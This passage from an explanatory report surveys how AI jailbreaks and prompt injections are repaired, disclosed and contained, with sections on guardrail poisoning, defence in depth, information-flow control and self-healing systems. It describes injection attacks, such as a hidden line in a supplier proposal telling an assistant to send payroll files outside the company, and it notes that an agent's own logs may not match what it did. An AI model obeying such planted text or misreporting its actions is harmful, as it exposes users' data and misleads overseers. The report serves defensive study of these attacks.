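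Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair, a newly trained classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The company restored the model on 1 July. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Anthropic also blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. If a jailbreak shifts the boundary slightly, the attacker gains access only to requests inside the margin. Anthropic says the Amazon technique did only this, because several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The margin protects against small classifier failures, but it also means that all users have some requests wrongly blocked.

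The 99% figure covers only the reported technique. Anthropic says full resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model. When it announced the repair, it said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports and would start responding to the most severe ones as soon as it confirmed them.

OpenAI tries to find attacks before outsiders do. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that operates a web browser for its user. The agent reads web pages and emails from strangers, so it is exposed to prompt injection. OpenAI trained another AI system to search for such attacks, which found some that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the user's resignation instead.

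OpenAI then trained the browser agent to resist the new attacks and sent the new version to all Atlas users. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. In terms of Majumdar and Chavan's model, the automated attacker is meant to raise the chance of discovery in each round. OpenAI's account doesn't give success rates before and after the update, so it doesn't show how much the update helped.

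OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. It advises users to give the agent narrow instructions and to keep it logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require access.

### Do these repairs last?

Sangfor's repairs have lasted so far. The guardrail scored 96.7 on the classical Chinese jailbreaks after the first update and 96.2 after five more. Over all six updates, its scores rose on five of six public tests and fell by 0.2 points on the other. Ming and colleagues credit this to training every version on all the earlier threats.

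However, Sangfor's rule for accepting an update could allow a slow decline, because it compares each update only with the previous version and allows a loss of up to five points. A guardrail's score on an old threat could therefore fall from 95 to 75 over four accepted updates. Sangfor could prevent this by also comparing each new version's score with the best score so far. Majumdar and Chavan's contract is even stricter, since it requires every update to block every attack in the collection.

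Repairs to the main model can be easier to undo. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports that further training could remove the safeguards from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a version of DeepSeek R1. These models are now old, and because the testers were trying to remove the safeguards, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training weakens them by accident. But it is a serious problem for any company that lets customers train its models further, because a customer could undo the company's repairs.

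A new version of a model may also keep an old weakness. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every direct harmful request, but a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged in every area they tested.

This doesn't show whether DeepSeek tried to fix the weakness and failed, or never tried. Either way, a simple regression test with known public jailbreaks would have caught it before release. The researchers accessed the model through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added a guardrail without retraining the model.

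Known weaknesses also persist because companies don't all adopt the defences that others already use. In July, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models to look for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as ones that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one would cost an attacker $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one at more than $14,000.

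Every weakness the testers found belonged to a known type that already has a defence. FAR.AI warns that its estimates assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, so a skilled attacker may do better. Within a week, other FAR.AI-linked writing mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### Could an attacker corrupt the learning process?

If a guardrail learns from the messages it receives, attackers can send messages meant to mistrain it, which is called poisoning. They might want it to treat a certain kind of harmful request as harmless, or to block so many harmless requests that the product becomes useless.

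Suppose a bank's guardrail automatically learned to block any sudden wave of unusual messages. A rival could send hundreds of strange but innocent questions about mortgages. The guardrail would learn to block them, and real customers might no longer be able to ask about mortgages.

At Sangfor, a wave of such messages would reach a person before it could affect training, and that person would probably see that the questions were harmless. Even when the team confirms a threat, the training data is mostly new examples written to fit the team's description, so an attacker has little direct control over it.

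Ming and colleagues say they keep the human step partly because it makes the system hard to poison. The argument is reasonable, but they don't report trying to poison the system. The human step takes only two of the 16 hours, so removing it would save little time.

Human reviewers can still make mistakes or be overloaded. An attacker could send many groups of 30 similar messages to waste their time. If each group took ten minutes to judge, 50 groups would take more than eight hours, and a real threat might have to wait.

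Tests on held-out examples, which the system never uses for training, give some further protection. If poisoned data taught the guardrail to ignore a known threat, its score on the held-out examples of that threat would fall. An update that lowered the score by more than five points would fail the test.

The update would pass these tests if the poisoned guardrail failed only on messages with some rare feature that no test message had. An attacker might also corrupt the tests if they came from the same traffic as the training data. It is therefore safer to include some tests from other sources, such as the public ones that Ming and colleagues used in their evaluation.

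Training each version from the original base model makes it easier to recover from poisoned data. If Sangfor discovered that the round 3 data was poisoned, it could delete that data and train a clean guardrail. If each version were instead trained from the previous one, the effects of the poison could remain in the weights even after the data was deleted.

### What if anyone can download the model?

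In the cases so far, the developer or operator has controlled the copy that needs repair. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Struppek and colleagues point out that the developer can't patch those copies after release.

DeepSeek could repair V4-Pro on its own service and publish new weights. But someone who has already downloaded V4-Pro can keep the old version forever and run it without a guardrail. The weakness stays in that copy permanently, so the copy isn't "healed" even in the weakest of the three meanings. Signed updates and version numbers don't help, because whoever controls the copy wants the old version.

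The problem is smaller when the owner wants the weakness fixed. A hospital that runs an open-weight chatbot for its patients can put a better guardrail in front of it or replace the model. As with any other software, the hospital still has to learn about the weakness and make the change.

If someone downloads an open-weight model to misuse it, the only safeguards are the ones its developer built in before release, and further training may remove those. Developers of these models have more reason to test for known jailbreaks before release, since they can't recall the model afterwards. Even thorough testing can't rule out a jailbreak that somebody discovers a year later.

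Open weights also help defenders by letting them retrain guardrails more freely. Sangfor built its guardrail on Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model, and Peng and colleagues retrained a guardrail whose weights Meta had published.

### Who should hear about a new jailbreak?

A developer can't repair a weakness that nobody reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that people who discover jailbreaks often have nowhere suitable to report them. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to AI companies and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so both have first-hand experience and an interest in better reporting channels.

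They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Any programmes that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) have for reporting security flaws exclude jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that produce help with chemical or biological weapons, but participants have to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. A researcher whose jailbreak also works on another company's model may not be free to tell that company. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't pay, but anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality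 agreement, tell other affected companies and publish at an agreed time.

Another problem is that each company judges the severity of jailbreaks in its own products. SecurityWeek reported a dispute in June 2026 over a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some examples hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere. Anthropic may have been right, but outsiders had no agreed standard for checking its assessment.

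Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0. A jailbreak that developers can't fix soon may get a higher score than the basic calculation gives.

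Under this scale, a jailbreak's severity can change even if the model doesn't. In Anthropic's example, a user tricks a model into finding Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used Java library. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021 if, as the example assumes, no other tool could find the flaw then. It would score 0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading standards, accept reports all year and limit confidentiality agreements. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them and alert every affected company. Researchers could publish a description of their findings after a fix or a set waiting period, and the clearinghouse would publish figures on how long repairs take.

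Their template is CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. The project is at an early stage and depends on the companies' cooperation.

Google has objected to disclosure programmes for jailbreaks. It says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields, so it prefers users to report them through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Peng and colleagues' experiments and Sangfor's updates support this reply. Google's argument is stronger for the underlying model, which may stay vulnerable even after a guardrail blocks the known attacks. Reports are still worth accepting, because a quick repair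 to the guardrail is useful while the longer work continues.

Companies may also fear lawsuits. If a company records that its model can help with a weapon, and someone later uses the model that way, the record could help victims show negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this gives companies a reason to ignore reports. An independent clearinghouse would reduce the problem, because a company couldn't easily claim it had never received the report.

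A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models in one place, which would give attackers a strong reason to break into it. The usual practice of publishing a vulnerability after it is fixed also works badly for open-weight models, because no fix reaches the copies that people have already downloaded. For those models, the clearinghouse could warn operators that they need a guardrail and describe the risk publicly in general terms, but it might have to keep the working jailbreak secret indefinitely.

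## What does defence in depth add while a flaw is open?

Defence in depth limits what an attacker can do with a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Suppose a company's AI assistant can read staff files and send email. An employee asks it to summarise a supplier's proposal and email the summary to her manager. The supplier has hidden a line of white text in the proposal, telling the assistant to find the payroll files and send them to an outside address. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same attack using a malicious email.

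Language models can't reliably distinguish the text they should work on from the instructions they should follow. This flaw has no patch, so the company has to rely on other layers of defence.

### What can each layer stop?

An input filter scans the proposal before the assistant reads it. If the filter recognises the hidden line as an attack, the assistant never sees it. But ordinary documents also contain harmless instructions, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, three of them filters, on 60 tasks that required an agent to follow helpful instructions like these. With no defence, an agent running GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks. With two of the filters, it completed 0% and 10%.

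The third filter, PromptGuard2, did not hurt the agent's performance when there was no attack. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38% to 27%, but the agent completed only 21% of its tasks under attack, because PromptGuard2 discards the whole document when it detects an injection. An attacker who only wanted to stop the agent from working could therefore do so by planting an injection that the filter would detect. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a similar problem on an older set of tests, where a filter cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack from 61% to 32%.

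Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions in documents. In Li and colleagues' tests, 9% of attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained this way, compared with 12% against the original. Only 1.9% of attacks succeeded against it in *AgentDojo* (2024), an older collection of 97 mostly simpler tasks, so a low success rate for one set of attacks is weak evidence of a low rate for another.

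If tool permissions let the assistant open only the supplier's proposal during this task, it can't read the payroll files even if it obeys the hidden line. Network limits could stop the theft one step later. If the mail server accepts only internal recipients from the assistant, and a firewall blocks its other connections, the assistant can't send the files outside the company. Neither layer depends on detecting the attack, so rewording the hidden line doesn't help the supplier.

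These limits have to be outside the model. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that a rule in the assistant's prompt, such as "always ask before deleting", is only another instruction, which the model can ignore or an attacker can override.

Monitoring can limit the damage if the other layers fail. If an assistant that should be summarising one proposal starts opening 300 payroll files, a monitor could suspend it after the first few. This depends on recognising that something is wrong, and some files may already have leaked by then. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) warns that an agent's own logs may not match what it did. It is safer to use records from the file and mail servers.

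All five layers together might not stop a hidden line in the supplier's proposal that tells the assistant to describe that supplier as the cheapest. The attack requires only permission to read the proposal and write the summary, and the assistant needs both for its task.

### Do three layers multiply the protection?

Suppose the filter, the model's training and the monitor each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, or 10 attacks in 10,000.

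Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three layers for a common reason, perhaps because they use a language that was rare in the training data for all three. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it must miss 5 of the other 95 in every 100 attacks, or about 5.3% of them. If the layers fail independently on those, the total share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501,

or about 501 attacks in 10,000. That is 50 times as many as before, but a company that tested each layer separately would have measured the same 10% in both cases.

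Adding a different kind of layer is usually better than adding another of the same kind. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, but a network limit that stopped 90% of attacks in any language would cut the share of attacks that get through all the layers from 5% to 0.5%.

The calculation also assumes that attackers choose their attacks at random. An attacker who discovers the common weakness will use it every time and always get through.

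### Do separately built defences fail independently?

Engineers studied this question long before AI assistants existed. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several people independently write programs for the same task, and the programs vote on each answer. If one version makes a mistake, the others should outvote it. This works well only if the versions rarely make mistakes on the same input.

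John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another version they trusted.

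Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some students made the same mistakes, including some at different universities. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

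Knight and Leveson tested only one small program and warned that the result might not hold for others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused these critics of inaccuracy in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment shows that extra versions may help much less than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests, but not that they are useless. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can establish that versions fail independently when the software must almost never fail.

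N-version programming was too expensive for most projects, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are trying the idea again. They will probably run into the same problem, because the PATCHBENCH results suggest that AI agents also tend to fail on the same tasks.

There is less evidence on layers of AI safeguards, but it points the same way. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which attackers defeated a combination of two defences 100% of the time. Both defences train a model to tell instructions from data, so they may well share weaknesses. Attackers in the same study got past 12 other defences with similar ease. The attackers adapted to the defences, so casual attackers would probably do worse. The study also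 provides little evidence about combining a trained model with a firm limit on what it can do.

### Can a system limit what an injected instruction does?

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built PRUDENTIA, an agent that uses information-flow control. It builds on FIDES, an earlier system by Costa and colleagues. PRUDENTIA labels each piece of data by whether its source is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. In the example of the supplier's proposal, PRUDENTIA would work roughly as follows.

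1. The planner, the model that decides which tools to use, reads the employee's request, which the system trusts.
2. The planner opens the proposal. Because an outsider wrote it, the system stores the text under a name such as #proposal and shows the planner only the name.
3. The planner asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise #proposal. That model reads the hidden line but can't open files or send anything. The system stores its answer as #summary.
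4. The planner asks to email #summary to the manager. An ordinary program checks the request and allows it, because the planner chose the action and the recipient without reading any untrusted text.

The hidden line might still spoil the summary, but it never reaches the planner, so it can't make the planner open the payroll files or change the recipient.

This stops working when the planner has to read the untrusted text to know what to do. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to carry out ten jobs listed in an email. Once the planner has read the email, the system treats the planner's decisions as untrusted and asks the employee to approve each job. PRUDENTIA can instead ask her to vouch for the email before the planner reads it, so she is asked once instead of ten times. But if the email contains a hidden instruction, vouching for the email removes the protection against that instruction.

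Kolluri and colleagues tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a set of attacks on agents that use web browsers. The attacks diverted a basic agent between 14.6% and 61.1% of the time, depending on the model and website. None succeeded against PRUDENTIA, but the tasks made this result easier to achieve. The agent only had to comment on a post or upvote it, which it could do without reading the untrusted text.

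The AgentDojo tasks are a better test of the drawbacks. Using GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of them with no human approvals and 80.0% when it could ask for approval. A basic agent that needed approval for every important action completed 35.1% without approvals and 72.3% with them. So PRUDENTIA needed far less supervision without completing fewer tasks. With the older GPT-4o, it cost roughly four to ten times as much to run as a simpler agent with the same checks, though this was less than seven cents per task. Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce the cost.

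The loss was much larger when Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o in 2025. Attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent and never against FIDES. But when there was no attack, FIDES reduced the share of banking tasks completed from 98.8% to 52.5%, and of office tasks from 75% to 59%. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent.

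These guarantees depend on correct labels. If the system mistakenly marks the supplier's proposal as trusted, the planner will read the hidden line. PRUDENTIA also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who can alter them.

### What do stricter limits cost?

Other designs have done badly on tasks that an agent can't plan in advance. These are Li and colleagues' results with GPT-4o:

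| Defence | How it limits the agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limits | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the allowed tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan and checks changes to it | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the whole plan at the start | 0% | 0% |

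CaMeL's perfect security means little here because its agent couldn't complete any tasks. Li and colleagues did not test PRUDENTIA, and they told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which would have removed one of PRUDENTIA's main ways of completing difficult tasks.

Agents that use a command line seem especially hard to restrict. *INFUSE* (2026) tested versions of Progent and CaMeL adapted to this setting. Progent reduced completed tasks by 64–75% on three of four models, and the CaMeL-style defence did little to stop the attacks. Only extra training of the model measurably improved security. One likely reason is that a command line can read, delete and send almost anything, so permission to use it is very broad.

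More precise permissions might block less useful work. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, propose letting each part of an action come only from certain sources. A document could supply the text of an email, for example, but never its recipient. Their system accepted no unsafe actions when they replayed 3,746 events from existing tests. When they treated all sources as equally trusted, it accepted 94% of the actions it should have refused. They have not yet tested it on attackers who adapt to it.

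Muruaga's system restricts combinations of actions. An assistant may need to read private files for one task and email outsiders for another, but doing both in the same session could leak the files. The system therefore keeps a record of the session and blocks the email if the assistant has already read something private.

To test this, Muruaga assumed that the attack had already fooled the model and inserted the attacker's command directly. Between 75% and 100% of attempts to steal data in AgentDojo worked without the system, depending on the type of task, and none worked with it. The agent's task completion rate also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The system can refuse only combinations that somebody has listed, and it would also hinder an employee with a good reason to send payroll files to an outside accountant.

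### When do temporary shields become a problem?

Owners of ordinary software can also add layers while they wait for a patch. They can write a rule that blocks the known exploit, switch off the vulnerable feature, or isolate the machine from the network.

People running Langflow had to wait 29 days after the advisory for a fixed release. They could quickly have added a rule that blocked requests resembling the published exploit, but an attacker might have got past it by writing the request differently. Blocking the whole public endpoint would have stopped every version of the attack from outside, as well as attacks on two other flaws in that endpoint that were not yet public, but visitors could no longer have used the public chatbots.

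A shield can make an owner feel safe enough to put off the patch. If an unprotected server has a 1% chance of a break-in each day, a rule that blocks 90% of attacks cuts that chance to 0.1%.

| What the owner does | Chance of a break-in before the patch |
|---|---|
| Patches after 30 days, with no shield | 26% |
| Adds the shield and patches after 30 days | 3% |
| Adds the shield and patches after a year | 31% |

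An owner who uses the shield as a reason to wait a year is therefore slightly worse off than one who never had it. The shield may also weaken over time. Attackers learn ways around the rule, and an administrator who doesn't know why it was there may delete it or move the server to another network. Souppaya and Scarfone advise setting a date for the proper fix, which makes a long delay less likely.

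### Do layers matter more when attackers find flaws faster?

Red Hat argues that defence in depth helps protect systems while a flaw is open. Its vice president of product security, Vincent Danen, writes that finding flaws faster doesn't help a defender who relies only on patching, because some time will always pass between discovery and repair. He gives the example of SELinux, a part of Linux that restricts which files each program can use and what actions it can take. An attacker who takes over a web server protected by SELinux can reach only what the server itself is allowed to use. Other protections can force an attacker to combine several flaws when one would otherwise be enough.

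Red Hat sells products with these protections and gives no measurements of how much they help. Still, the argument is reasonable because backlogs of known but unpatched flaws are growing.

The main objection is that automated attackers may be able to find a flaw in each layer and combine the flaws. Microsoft already uses AI agents to search its own cloud services for such combinations, and an attacker could run a similar search. Danen himself expects AI to produce chains of exploits "at machine speed".

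Suppose a system has three independent layers, and an attacker has a usable flaw in each of them 10% of the time. The attacker can get through all three only 0.1% of the time, or about 9 hours a year, compared with 36 days for a single layer. If tools that find flaws faster raise the 10% to 50%, the attacker can get through all three 12.5% of the time, or about 46 days a year, compared with 183 days for a single layer. The three layers then cut the exposure by a factor of four instead of 100. Faster discovery makes layers more necessary but also less effective, so they can't replace quick repairs.

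An attacker also benefits from knowing which layer blocked an attempt. Suppose each try has a one in ten chance of getting past each of three layers. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs 1,000 tries on average. That falls to about 30 if the attacker can see which layer blocked each try and can reuse what got past the earlier layers. A system should therefore give the same error message whichever layer blocks a request, and suspend users whose requests are repeatedly blocked.

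Repeated attempts help an attacker much less against a firm limit. If the mail server refuses all outside recipients, the supplier can't get the payroll files out by email, however many times they reword the hidden line. They would have to find another way out of the network or a flaw in the mail server. That flaw would at least be in ordinary code, which developers know how to patch.

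## Can regular restoration stop an attacker who keeps returning?

An attacker who gets past every layer can stay for months if nobody notices. Proactive recovery is meant to shorten such stays. The owner rebuilds each machine from a clean copy and replaces its keys on a schedule, even if nobody has detected an intrusion.

Suppose a company resets its chatbot server every 24 hours but doesn't know about the flaw that lets an attacker in. The attacker notices each reset and needs 6 hours to break in again, so they control the server for the remaining 18 hours, or 75% of the time. Resetting every 8 hours would cut this to 2 hours in 8, or 25%, and resetting every 6 hours would leave the attacker no time in control.

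Resets have to be frequent relative to the time the attacker needs to break back in, though. If the attacker writes a script that repeats the break-in within a minute, daily resets leave them in control 99.9% of the time, and hourly resets 98% of the time.

### How does proactive recovery work?

*Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) describes a service that keeps giving correct answers while an attacker controls some of its machines. The service runs on several machines called replicas, each with a full copy of the data. A compromised replica may give false answers, stop responding, or work normally until the attacker needs it.

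The service needs 3*f* + 1 replicas to tolerate *f* compromised ones, so four replicas can tolerate one. A user's program accepts an answer once *f* + 1 replicas (two of the four) return the same one, because at least one of those two must be uncompromised. The replicas also need 2*f* + 1 of them (three of the four) to agree on the order in which to carry out requests. Any two groups of three share at least two replicas, at least one of which is uncompromised, so the attacker can't make the service settle on two conflicting orders.

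Without recovery, these guarantees end once a third of the replicas have failed, however long that takes. An attacker who captures one replica in January and another in June controls two of the four and can break the service. With recovery, the attacker can capture any number of replicas over the years, as long as fewer than a third are faulty within the same window of vulnerability. This window equals the longest time between a replica's failure and its recovery, plus twice the longest interval between key changes.

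Each replica recovers in four steps.

1. A hardware timer interrupts the replica and starts a small recovery program, which sits in memory that the attacker can't alter.
2. The recovery program saves the replica's data and restarts the machine from a read-only copy of its software.
3. The replica replaces the keys it shares with other machines, so an attacker who copied the old ones can't impersonate it. Its permanent private key never leaves a separate security chip.
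4. The replica compares hashes of its data with those of the other replicas and fetches any part that is corrupt or out of date.

The replicas take turns, because restarting too many at once could interrupt the service even without an attack.

Castro and Liskov tested this with a file server on four replicas. With a smaller collection of files, the slowest recovery took about 43 seconds, including 30 for the restart, which allowed a window of 4 minutes. With a larger collection, it took 144 seconds, which allowed a window of 10.5 minutes. They simulated the restarts, the timer and the security chip, and nobody attacked the system, so the test is evidence about speed but not security. An attacker could try to lengthen the window by flooding the network, so the replicas time each other's recoveries and alert an administrator if one takes too long.

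The limit of one third is hardest to keep when all the replicas run the same software. An attacker with a working exploit for one replica can use it on the others a minute later, well within the window. Castro and Liskov acknowledge that replicas that tend to fail together may be no safer than a single machine. They suggest using different operating systems, or generating a slightly different version of the program at each recovery so that the attacker has only minutes to adapt the exploit. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to expect that even separately written programs would share some flaws.

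The method also works only if honest replicas give identical answers to the same request. A language model's answers often vary, so the method suits the databases and file servers around a model better than the model itself.

### How often should a defender reset?

The best interval between resets depends on the cost of each reset. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a server, a password or a key. Either player can move at any time, at a cost, and a move always gives that player control. Neither player sees the other's moves, so a player finds out who was in control only by moving. A player's score is the share of the time they control the resource, minus the average cost of their moves over time.

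Suppose the defender moves every 24 hours and the attacker every 6, each starting at a random time. The attacker's next move comes 3 hours after a reset on average, so the attacker controls the server for 21 hours in 24, or 87.5% of the time. The share was 75% in the earlier example because the attacker there started work only after noticing the reset and then needed six hours, while a move in the game takes effect at once.

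If the defender moves every *D* hours and the attacker every *A* hours, the attacker's average share of the time is

- 1 − *A*/(2*D*) when the defender is slower
- *D*/(2*A*) when the defender is faster.

For example, if the defender resets the server every 3 hours and the attacker attacks every 6, the attacker takes over in only half of the intervals between resets. Each takeover lasts half an interval on average, so the attacker controls the server 25% of the time.

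A defender who resets the system often enough can make attacks unprofitable. On average, each attack gives the attacker control for at most half the time between resets. If an attack costs as much as 3 hours of control are worth to the attacker, resetting slightly more often than every 6 hours makes the average attack a loss, and a rational attacker gives up.

Regular resets work only if each one is a small burden on the defender. If a reset is as bad for the defender as losing control of the server for one hour, resetting every 6 hours uses up about 17% of the server's value. If it is as bad as losing control for five hours, as it might be when staff have to rebuild a physical machine by hand, the same schedule uses up 83%. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore favour virtual machines, which owners can rebuild quickly from a clean image.

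The defender also has to keep resetting after the attacks stop. In the case where resetting takes little effort, if each player instead keeps choosing the best response to the other's current schedule, the game is stable only when the defender resets every 6 hours and the attacker strikes every 18. The attacker breaks even but still controls the server for a sixth of the time.

If an attacker can learn when the last reset happened, a fixed timetable lets them predict the next one and strike just after it. Van Dijk and colleagues show that a defender can prevent this by randomizing the intervals so that past resets don't help predict the next. The attacker's best strategy is then to attack at regular intervals. But this assumes that the attacker learns of a reset only by attacking again. If malware on the server reports to its owner every minute, the attacker will notice when the reports stop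 and can break in again immediately, even if the resets are randomly timed.

Defenders also benefit from information, so van Dijk and colleagues recommend close monitoring to help a defender choose when to move. They left open how best to use this information in the original game, and *QFlip* (2019) explores a strategy that learns from the results of its own moves.

The basic game has only one resource, but real services often run on several machines. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes an extension, FlipThem, in which an attacker must capture either all of several resources or just one of them. This difference matters for a service like Castro and Liskov's. Suppose an attacker controls each of its four replicas 10% of the time, independently. Corrupting the service's answers requires controlling at least two replicas at once, which happens about 5% of the time. But the attacker can read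 the data about 34% of the time, because every replica has a full copy and controlling any one is enough.

### What happened when TNO tested its own self-healing software?

A defender can also restore a machine as soon as an attack is detected. Gijsen and colleagues evaluated SH4CS, software that does this. It comes from TNO, the Dutch research organisation where several of them work.

SH4CS builds on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers. Kubernetes regularly checks whether each program still responds, and restarts its container from a clean image if it doesn't. SH4CS puts a small helper program beside each container to intercept these checks. When the helper detects signs of an attack, it leaves the check unanswered, and Kubernetes restarts the container. The restart erases any malware in the container's memory or temporary files.

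In the test, each helper had a single rule. It triggered a restart when it saw signs of a break-in or credential theft, followed by signs of malicious code running.

The researchers attacked the Damn Vulnerable Web Application, a practice website with deliberate flaws. Their scripts first guessed a password by trying many, then injected database commands in one scenario and operating system commands in the other. The researchers ran each scenario ten times, with two rounds of attack and restart per run.

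| Scenario | Average time to detect the attack | Average time to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Database commands | 3.2 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
| System commands | 3.8 seconds | 9.6 seconds |

Every attack worked, but SH4CS detected each one and removed the malicious code. The times are for the first attack in each run, because times for the second attack were distorted by a setting that makes the software ignore repeated signs of the same attack for a while.

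The system took only thirteen seconds to go from attack to clean container, but the test was easy. The researchers knew which attacks were coming and wrote the rule to match. They attacked one web server with hand-written scripts, although they had designed a harder test with four servers, a program that mines cryptocurrency, and an AI agent that adapts its attacks. Restarting the web server also wouldn't undo any changes to the database, which runs in a separate container.

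The researchers used a mathematical model to estimate how four servers would do. Their target was for an average of at least 75% of the containers to be running and clean. A simple calculation for one container shows why the speed of detection matters. If the attacker needs a minute on average to break in and a restart takes 10 seconds, a detection time of *d* seconds leaves the container clean and running for a share of

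60 / (60 + *d* + 10).

This is at least 75% if *d* is 10 seconds or less. The researchers' model is stricter because it also lets an infection spread from one container to the next. If breaking in took an average of one minute and spreading took an average of 15 seconds, SH4CS would have to detect an infection within about 3 seconds. If breaking in took 10 minutes, 18 seconds would be enough.

Gijsen and colleagues conclude that the 75% target is feasible in every scenario they modelled. Their measurements cast doubt on this for the fastest attack. The 3 seconds have to cover both detection and the wait for the next Kubernetes check, but detecting the system commands alone took 3.8 seconds in the test. The target is also only an average, so a service would meet it even if all four of its containers failed together for a quarter of the time.

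### Why did the software stop responding to attacks?

The experiments also exposed two problems, both caused by mechanisms that keep a healing system from restarting containers too readily. These mechanisms are necessary because every restart takes a container offline for about 10 seconds. Without them, an attacker could disrupt the website just by repeatedly imitating an attack to trigger restarts.

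In SH4CS, the helper raises its threat level when it detects an attack technique and lowers it after 60 seconds. Until then, it ignores further signs of the same technique. Suppose the helper detects an attack after 4 seconds and Kubernetes has restarted the container by second 14. An attacker who repeats the attack immediately has about 50 seconds before the helper can respond to that technique again. If the attacker has finished using the technique by then, the helper may miss the second break-in.

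The other problem was that Kubernetes treats a program as broken when its container restarts too often, and waits before starting it again. In the experiments, SH4CS could restart the container five times before these delays began. While the container is down, neither the attacker nor legitimate users can use it. Other researchers found the same problem when they tested self-healing on a commercial industrial controller.

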